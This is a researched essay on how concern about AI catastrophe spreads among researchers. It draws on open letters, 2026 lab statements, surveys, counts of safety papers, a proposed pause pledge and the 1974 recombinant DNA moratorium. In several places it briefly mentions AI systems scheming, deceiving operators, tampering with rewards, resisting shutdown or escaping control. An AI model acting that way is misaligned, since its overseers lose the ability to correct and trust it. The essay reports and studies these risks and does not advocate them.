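Real people's thresholds are less exact than those in Granovetter's square. Macy and Evtushenko therefore let each person's chance of acting rise gradually as the number of others acting approaches the threshold. In one version of their model, someone with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of acting when only one other person has. A single missing person is then much less likely to stop the spread, and action can sometimes start in a group where nobody is willing to go first. So one cautious researcher probably matters less than Granovetter's example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko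 still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of action that does not reflect what its members want.

People also respond only to actions they can see. Ten worried engineers at ten companies may never learn of one another, but a public list of signatures shows them all how many people have signed. Open letters are therefore useful even when they don't achieve what they ask for.

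### The letters of 2015 and 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico for a private meeting on AI's future. That month it published an open letter asking for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

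Yann LeCun and Thomas Dietterich signed too. LeCun later dismissed talk of an existential threat, and Dietterich later objected to surveys that asked about one, but neither necessarily changed his mind. The letter referred to avoiding "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction, so a researcher could sign it while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Hinton, for example, still believed at the time that AI smarter than people was decades away.

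The letter therefore seems to have revealed mild agreement that already existed. It may have made the subject more respectable, but not by much. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded people working on alignment as "very fringe". The AI Impacts surveys began only in 2016, so nobody can compare researchers' answers from before and after the letter.

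The Future of Life Institute's next famous letter, in March 2023, went much further. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the frontier labs did not pause. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, and the number of signatures eventually passed 30,000. Anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence of what AI researchers in particular thought.

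Hinton, who was still working at Google, did not sign. When he left in May, he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise the company publicly while he worked there. He was already deeply worried in March, despite his silence.

Later that May, Hinton did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called only for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. The Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In Granovetter's terms, the Center was trying to show people that enough others had already acted.

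Hinton and Bengio, the two best-known converts of 2023, said that the abilities of language models had changed their minds, and both changed their minds before signing any letter or statement that year. Among conference authors in general, the average estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome was lower in October 2023 than in 2022. The letters may have persuaded some individuals, but they did not visibly convert large numbers of researchers.

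### Lab employees speak up in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI research. They explained that they did not simply slow down themselves because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. This is also a threshold problem, because every lab might be willing to slow down if enough others did, but none might be willing to go first.

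Signatories agreed on the request more than on the danger. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, supported the same request without expressing a fear of catastrophe, commenting that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had better be deliberate about how they introduce it.

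Many of the signatories must have already held the opinions that the statement revealed. Micah Carroll works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Chris Olah had spent years on safety research. Others seem to have changed their minds more recently, but because of AI's progress rather than the statement. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after three years working on measuring AI capabilities.

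The executives' signatures make the total harder to interpret. An employee who had feared annoying the company could now sign safely, so more of the existing concern became visible. But an employee with no strong opinion might have signed because the boss had. A confidential survey of the same staff would help separate these two groups.

Jacob Coxon made a much greater sacrifice by resigning from Anthropic, which he announced on X on 8 September 2026. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of caring more about beating each other and their global rivals than about safety. He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". He urged readers not to underestimate the technology, and said that some of the people building it believed it could threaten human life by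 the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). His resignation is therefore better evidence of sincere belief than signing a statement that senior management had endorsed. But it is evidence about only one person, and reaching 100 million people doesn't show that they were persuaded.

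The reaction inside Anthropic is better evidence of hidden opinion. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He replied within about a day, when neither company had responded to reporters. Because he agreed so quickly and already worked on the problem, he had almost certainly held this opinion for a while. But now a senior employee was willing to say it publicly about his own employer.

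Others followed that month, including Paul Christiano and OpenAI's Dean Ball, who warned about loss of control. Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak, but the July break-in at Hugging Face had given all of them the same new reason to worry. The order in which they spoke therefore does not prove that one influenced another.

More than a thousand lab employees had also gone public before Coxon, by signing a statement in July. But its 1,171 signatories asked governments for help and blamed no company, so employees could sign it and remain loyal. Accusing an employer of recklessness has a higher threshold, so a researcher might sign the July statement without hesitation but wait for dozens of colleagues to speak out before writing what Coxon wrote.

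### Effective altruism and the forums

Concern about AI had spread through overlapping communities long before the 2026 statements. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces these communities to the early 2000s. Their members were interested in existential risk, effective altruism (the effort to find the ways of doing the most good), and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority). Ahmed and colleagues argue that these groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

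"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four activities that sustain the AI safety community: web forums and career advising, forecasting when AI will reach certain abilities, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is close gives a student a reason to seek career advice, which may lead to a job writing safety papers that other members discuss on the forums.

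Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined computer science undergraduate who cares about the field's ethical consequences. Looking for like-minded people, the student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI) and follows debates on the forums. The student then chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building large language models, and reads forum papers on safety in the evenings.

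Selection and persuasion are hard to separate in this story. The student was already concerned about ethics and went looking for people who felt the same, but might never have worried about extinction without the group and its reading list. Once the student is involved, their friends, reading and career all depend partly on the danger being real, which makes it harder to stop believing in it. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but do not measure how many of its members would have been worried anyway.

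Money helped the community to grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt later that year, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong.

Until recently, these networks had not reached most machine-learning researchers, and most of those Gates interviewed in early 2022 had never heard of AI alignment. The audience has since grown quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to the MATS training programme rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

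A forum gives a worried researcher somewhere to talk without fear of ridicule, but it can also mislead them about what people elsewhere think. Strong proponents of AI risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Bensinger in his 2017 prediction, overestimated how worried other people were. This is the opposite error from pluralistic ignorance, and it comes from hearing a view too often rather than too rarely.

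### Are the networks closed?

Critics argue that the AI safety community mostly confirms what it already believes. The publication Transformer describes a field in which funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and are often close friends or couples. It warns that people in this setting may mistake groupthink for truth. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this network funds some criticism of itself.

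Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, rather than in journals or at conferences. Writers can join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, only after earning existing members' trust, even if they work on alignment professionally. Some language researchers outside this community complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, ignore mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods.

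A more serious worry is that the community misreads its evidence. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" by AI systems to attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, in which researchers saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. They may therefore be too ready to interpret an odd output as a sign of a rogue system.

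Shared sources also make agreement less informative. When 20 researchers are worried, their agreement is stronger evidence if each worked through the problem alone than if they all became worried by reading the same essay, because one mistake in the essay could make all of them wrong.

Defenders reply that the field had good reasons to build its own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, since overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to a chatbot. Forums can offer detailed criticism within days. The field was also tiny for about a decade, so its members had few other people to talk to.

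Other academics' suspicion of AI safety helped keep the field small. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared it to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". When outsiders refuse to take a field seriously, its researchers tend to talk mostly to each other.

These replies explain why the networks are closed, but they do less to show that closed networks are harmless. The need for speed is a good reason to skip a slow journal, but not to avoid outside critics altogether. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, one common answer was close to what the critics allege: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

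Another defence is the community's track record, as in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*. One commenter objected that there was no clear evidence that the movement had improved the course of AI, and that films such as *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous superintelligence familiar decades ago. People who expected rapid progress have predicted AI capabilities better than most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys, but a forecast that AI will permanently escape human control cannot be confirmed before it happens.

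Closed circles exist on the other side of the argument too. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a claim, from the journal issue that contains the study by Ahmed and colleagues, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. In many university departments, a researcher who never hears anyone defend the case for catastrophe has no more independent evidence than a member of a forum where that case goes unchallenged. Both would learn more from results checked by people outside their circle.

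## Does concern lead researchers to value or do safety work?

Most AI researchers want society to put more effort into safety research, but only a small share of their papers are about safety. Some of those who fear a catastrophe also work on making models more capable.

### Support for safety research

In all three of its surveys, AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it already does. Grace and colleagues report that the share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The full answers are in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

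| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

Nearly all the growth in support for safety research was in the strongest answer, "much more". Higher estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome do not explain this growth, because the mean estimate rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and fell back to 9% in 2023, while support stayed at its new level.

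One reason may be that the question covered much more than catastrophic risk. AI Impacts defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and its examples ranged from long-term existential risk to policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to their answers. A respondent who wanted much more work on bias and none on extinction would still be among the 70%.

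### Stuart Russell's problem

AI Impacts also showed respondents a more specific argument, in Stuart Russell's words, for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Russell argues that human values are hard to specify, so the objective people give a system may not match what they want. He also assumes instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable systems to protect themselves and gather resources. Finally, he argues that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values.

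Suppose a system plans a delivery driver's day by choosing the hours of driving, d, and the hours of rest, r, with d + r = 24, to maximise deliveries, which total 5d. The objective includes only one of the two variables (n = 2, k = 1), because it leaves out rest. The best plan is therefore d = 24 and r = 0. This result requires no hostility towards the driver, since each hour of rest means five fewer deliveries. The missing variable is easy to spot here, but it would be much harder to spot in a system that affects thousands of variables, and harder to correct if the system resisted being switched off.

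In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 39% thought it was equally valuable and 30% less valuable.

The gap is smaller than it sounds, since 70% thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. Researchers can also consistently call a problem important and work on something else. A doctor in 1900 could have thought cancer one of the gravest problems in medicine and still expected to save more lives by cleaning up the water supply. A researcher who expects highly advanced AI in the 2040s may prefer to wait and study systems closer to it. The problem's difficulty matters too, because a year spent on a very hard problem may produce nothing.

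By 2023, opinion on when to work on the problem had already begun to shift. The share of respondents who thought it less valuable to work on today than other problems fell from 40% in 2022 to 30% in 2023, but the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field also fell, from 21% to 13%.

Researchers may also agree that somebody should work on a problem without wanting to work on it themselves. In Vael Gates's 2022 interviews, 55 researchers discussed whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said they had different interests and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. The share who were interested is probably higher than it would be among researchers in general, because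 Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments.

### How much of AI research is about safety?

The share of machine-learning conference papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019 by its title and abstract. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS.

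In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics, from 0.5% of main-track papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva counted only papers about very capable systems, including work on aligning them, understanding their internal workings, or preventing misuse and catastrophe. This excludes most work on bias, which Silva classed as ethics, and work on making narrow systems more reliable, such as helping an image classifier handle blurred photographs.

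Broader definitions give very different totals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, also counts robustness and explainability as safety. *AI safety*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research across the sciences, lists 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone between 2019 and 2024. The count based on NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR has only 585 safety papers from all institutions over the same years. ETO covers a much wider range of publications, which explains some of the difference, but one university would hardly have more safety papers than three leading conferences if both counts used the same definition of safety. Even by its own count, ETO concluded in *Still a drop in the bucket*, using data up to the end of 2023, that safety was a very small share of AI research.

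Silva's breakdown by topic shows how little of this work is directly about the gravest risks:

| Main topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
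| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The last four topics add up to 28 of 2,182 papers. That understates the work on them, because Silva left out workshops, preprints and company reports, and many alignment researchers publish first on forums. Each paper also has only one main topic, so a method for detecting deception inside a model might count only as interpretability. On the other hand, Silva's definition includes any interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work, even if it was done mainly out of curiosity.

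Staff and money are harder to measure, and there seems to be no comparable yearly count of either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a May meeting that aimed to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities. It projects that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The safety funder Coefficient Giving has provided $205 million since January 2024, and even ten times that would be less than 1% of AI investment in 2026. But this comparison leaves out what the labs spend on their own safety teams, which could be much more.

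In 2023, 70% of researchers wanted more safety research, while 1.5% of that year's papers were about it. Most of those researchers could sincerely want more without doing it themselves, because another 1.5% of papers would have doubled the amount. Safety's share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, but this doesn't show that concern led researchers to change their work. AI Impacts respondents' average estimate of the chance of disaster had just fallen, and because their answers are anonymous, nobody can check whether the worried ones went on to write more safety papers. New models to study, new money and new recruits could all have produced the growth without established researchers becoming more afraid.

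### What gives safety work its standing

Machine-learning researchers tend to respect results they can measure, and the most popular safety topics produce such results. A red-teaming researcher can try 1,000 attacks on a chatbot, count how many succeed, and check whether a new defence lowers the number. Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics of this kind, compared with 69% of ethics papers. It is much harder to measure whether a future system would deceive its operators, because today's systems may have neither the ability nor a reason to do so. The capable chatbots that arrived in 2022 and 2023 therefore probably helped safety research by giving researchers something to test.

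Researchers can also publish safety work well enough to support an ordinary academic career. About 97% of the safety papers in Silva's count appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences rather than at specialist ethics venues. Carnegie Mellon's safety articles averaged 90 citations each, according to ETO, but without the average for its other AI articles, we can't tell whether safety work is cited more.

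Some safety research also makes money. Training a model on human feedback counts as alignment because it helps the model do what users ask, which also makes a chatbot easier to sell. A company has reason to pay for this work even if its managers dismiss the risk of extinction. Research on whether a model might secretly resist its developers has less obvious commercial value, though that could change if customers saw a model do so. This could be another reason why Silva's count includes 398 papers on alignment training and two on control.

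Its association with speculation has held safety research back. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. A young researcher who wanted to work on that risk had few respectable examples to follow. Interpretability and red-teaming avoid this problem because researchers can do either without discussing existential risk.

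### Does talk of extinction put researchers off?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that the field deals only with extinction, and lead people who reject predictions of extinction to resist safety measures that would be useful anyway. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would prefer to treat AI safety as part of a longer engineering tradition that includes the safety of aircraft and medicines, and they expect that doing so would also bring in more funding and support.

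To show how broad AI safety research already is, one review searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and selected 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, for example agents that tamper with their own reward signal, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

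The review is good evidence that researchers were doing many kinds of safety work, but the proportions it found depend on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so papers on robustness were bound to appear in large numbers. They also acknowledge leaving out the forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place.

Their claim that the link with extinction puts researchers off is plausible, but a review of published papers cannot test it. The researchers whom Gates and Burns surveyed disliked speculation and appeals to fear, which supports the claim. But safety's share of papers grew fastest just after the 2023 letters had led the public to associate AI with extinction, which is evidence against it. The link may have deterred some people and attracted others, or the share might have grown even faster without it.

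People most worried about catastrophe can reply that a broader definition would hide how little work addresses the gravest risks. If a field published 1,000 papers on noisy data and ten on systems that escape human control, a minister told that there were 1,010 safety papers might conclude that the gravest risks were being dealt with. Silva's count strengthens this reply, because even a definition centred on highly capable systems yielded only 28 papers mainly about deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

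Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not mean to diminish the importance of existential risk, and their proposal need not do so, because researchers could use "safety" broadly and still publish separate figures for work on loss of control. Silva criticises the field for neglecting Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers named in its abstract, and argues that the prevailing definition of safety treats some people's harm as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. Separate figures would reveal neglect of either concern, but would not show which deserves more money.

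### Building models despite the danger

Many researchers who think the danger is real still work on making AI more capable. Some may believe their own work is harmless. Renata, the invented researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, makes language models cheaper to train and has never built anything that could hurt anyone. But if she halves the cost of training, her company can train a model with twice the computation for the same money, which could bring dangerous systems closer.

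A more common-sense defence is that someone else would do the work anyway. The 2022 AI Impacts survey gives it some support. The median respondent estimated that AI would have progressed 25% less over the previous decade with only half as much research effort. If that is right, one resignation can hardly matter. But every researcher can use this defence, and a thousand of them could together slow the work considerably by leaving, even if each is right that leaving alone would change nothing.

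Researchers may also stay because they hope to influence a lab from inside. An employee can argue for more testing before a release, notice a problem that outsiders would never see, or refuse to work on something reckless. If the cautious people all left, less cautious ones might replace them. This is a good reason to stay for someone who has such influence, but a weak one for a junior engineer whose managers have never changed a decision on safety grounds. The salary and shares also make it tempting to overestimate one's influence. Staying can also mislead outsiders. As *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out, the public may think the risks cannot be so bad if the people who know the technology best keep building it.

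The need for frontier models is a stronger argument, but it applies to fewer people. Some failures may appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers can't study those failures until someone builds the systems and gives them access. This can justify a job testing or aligning a new model at a frontier lab. It is a much weaker justification for making the next model more capable, unless the lab would otherwise fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety work. That exception is risky because every lab can use it to justify keeping up with the others, and the labs then race to build the systems that need safety research.

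Finally, some researchers think the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2023 the average respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave extremely good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence a 23% chance and extremely bad ones 9%. Someone who accepts those estimates might decide that curing diseases and ending poverty are worth the risk. Critics can object that building such AI later is usually also an option. If waiting ten years would cut the 9% to 3%, that reduction should be weighed against ten years of lost benefits, including the lives that earlier cures would have saved. Critics can also object that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

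### A conditional pledge to stop work

If researchers keep building partly because they feel powerless alone, an agreement to act together might change what they do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge based on this idea in 2026. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The labs are provisionally OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work.

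The model is a recent moratorium on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. Synthetic biologists voluntarily stopped work they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

The organisers would first survey lab employees to find out which version of the pledge, if any, they would accept. They would then collect signatures on a secure website, verify where each person worked, and keep the signatories' names confidential unless the condition was met. The public would see only a running total for each lab, with the labs' names hidden. Nobody would have to go first, which would remove the main obstacle in Granovetter's threshold model.

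Requiring every lab to take part protects signatories from helping a rival, but it also lets a single lab keep the pledge from taking effect. Suppose N, the number of signatories needed at each lab, is 50. If six labs have 500 signatories each and the seventh has 49, nobody stops work, even though 3,049 people are willing to. The seventh lab might well be Chinese, because researchers in China could face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the condition easier to meet, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

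Many researchers in the United States depend on work visas, and those on an H-1B would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired. The organisers would have to verify employment without alerting employers, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to do this. No organisation was ready to carry out the proposal.

How much a walkout would slow AI is uncertain. One commenter argued that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders. The proposal's author replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that time to have a major effect may be running out. As AI systems take over more of the research, a walkout by human researchers will matter less.

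The pledge could be useful even if it never took effect. A large public total would show that many people were willing to risk their jobs, which is stronger evidence of concern than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, though weaker than resigning, as Coxon did. Even a very low total might help the case for regulation, since governments could no longer count on researchers to restrain the industry. But signing would carry little risk until the condition was nearly met, and people could probably withdraw if their circumstances changed. Some might sign early because they expected never to have to stop work, so the total would be most informative just before the last lab reached N.

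## Why did molecular biologists halt their own experiments in 1974?

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, and most of the fear that prompted it had gone by the end of the decade.

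Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA called plasmids, which they copy as they multiply. Researchers can cut a plasmid open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. They then insert a gene from another organism, seal the ring, and put it into a bacterium. One bacterium soon becomes billions, so researchers get a huge supply of the gene and perhaps of a useful product such as insulin. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a strain carrying a dangerous gene might infect a laboratory worker and spread.

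### A telephone call about a tumour virus

In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to a plasmid. His graduate student Janet Mertz intended to put the result into *E. coli*. That June she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, the microbiologist teaching the course, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because a virus already in laboratory use might turn out to cause cancer in people (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Fredrickson dealt with the consequences of Pollack's call as director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981.

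Berg had some reason to feel safe. Time's *DOOMSDAY* explains that many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that it had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine without apparent harm. Berg told Discover that the call annoyed him, but that he then realized he could not be sure the experiment was safe. He consulted virologists at the NIH and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate. He also presented the plan at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued until midnight. By the end of the year he had shelved the experiment.

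A challenge from a colleague, Pollack, changed Berg's mind without any new evidence about the virus. Pollack was his junior, so deference doesn't explain the change. Berg's evidence came from earlier human exposure to SV40, and it could not show what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium. He also gave up only part of the work. His laboratory went on joining SV40 to other DNA in the test tube, and Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that this work contributed to Berg's Nobel Prize in 1980.

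Mertz gave up more, and for a different reason. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she had taken a class at MIT on the military and eugenic uses of gene manipulation, and thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. In June 1972 she made hybrid DNA that could in theory multiply in *E. coli*. Multiplying it there might have made her the first person to clone a gene. Someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried, and she said she had destroyed the material in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, because of the hazard.

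Pollack was bolder in private than in public. In June 1971 he and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* suggesting that scientists give up part of their right to follow their curiosity regardless of the consequences. They never sent it because they feared retaliation from James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and their director at Cold Spring Harbor (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

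In January 1973 Berg helped gather about 100 scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Even Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had refused to share some of his own viruses unless other laboratories agreed to take precautions, recalled feeling less concerned afterwards. But when Berg tested his own staff, who studied SV40, all of them had antibodies to it. The virus had clearly been getting into them, although none had fallen ill.

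### From one laboratory to the whole field

Until 1972, joining DNA from two species took skills and materials that few laboratories had. Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis then showed that the restriction enzyme *Eco*RI leaves matching "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from different organisms join easily. In March 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid.

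Boyer described the work that June at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting in New England. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. Later that day, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the participants took about half an hour to decide to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. Singer and Söll warned in their letter, published in *Science* in September, that researchers might create plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

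In this case a technical advance raised concern, because a danger that one laboratory could avoid by cancelling an experiment might now arise anywhere. But somebody still had to ask for a discussion, and Singer already had a keen interest in the ethics of molecular biology.

The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and in April 1974 he met six colleagues at MIT, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore. Berg recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July they asked scientists to defer two kinds:

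- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also urged caution in joining animal DNA to plasmids, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

At least one signer had a motive besides worry. According to an account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen had asked to join the committee, but Berg turned him down. When Cohen found that the committee included no plasmid experts, he feared that its advice would single out his field and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg then invited him to sign, and Boyer signed too.

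The halt probably worked in large part because the field was small. Only "a very tiny number of people" did such work at the time, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025). Many of them met at the same conferences and depended on one another for materials, such as the *Eco*RI that Boyer's laboratory supplied, so it would have been hard to break the halt secretly. Pressure from funders helped in some places. The halt was not entirely voluntary in France, where a government research agency imposed similar limits when it reviewed grants that summer. The halt was also expected to be short, and it was narrow enough that biologists could observe it and still do most kinds of research.

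Reactions among microbiologists varied. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory, complained that the scientists could have presented their statement "less pompously". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped an experiment he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting, also at Asilomar, ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended. Working groups had prepared proposals on plasmids, animal viruses, and the DNA of higher organisms.

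The plasmid group's long list of restrictions angered some of the audience. Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, demanded that the group's members raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* similarly reports that biochemists did most of the field's early experiments and knew less than microbiologists about managing biological risks. Some had been careless as a result. Fredrickson describes researchers sucking virus cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a plug of cotton for protection. The same inexperience may have made them too alarmed once they began to think about infection. Anderson later called them "innocents abroad", worrying about hazards that nobody knew to exist.

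Participants from the same discipline did not always agree about the risks, though. Anderson and William Smith, another British scientist, presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Curtiss and Stanley Falkow, who also knew bacteria well, were among the more cautious people there. Among the virologists, most of the animal virus group thought existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough, but Lewis wrote a minority report asking for safer carriers of the DNA first. Specialists also worried about being regulated by outsiders. Falkow complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

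Seniority did not decide which side people took either. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but he now called for an end to the moratorium without the plasmid group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Lederberg, who had advised Berg when Berg suspended his own experiment, feared recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Both men had Nobel prizes, but the organisers they opposed were also leaders of the field. Junior scientists had less influence. Sydney Brenner, a British member of the organising committee, later said that "pretty old people" had held the real discussions while the graduate students kept quiet.

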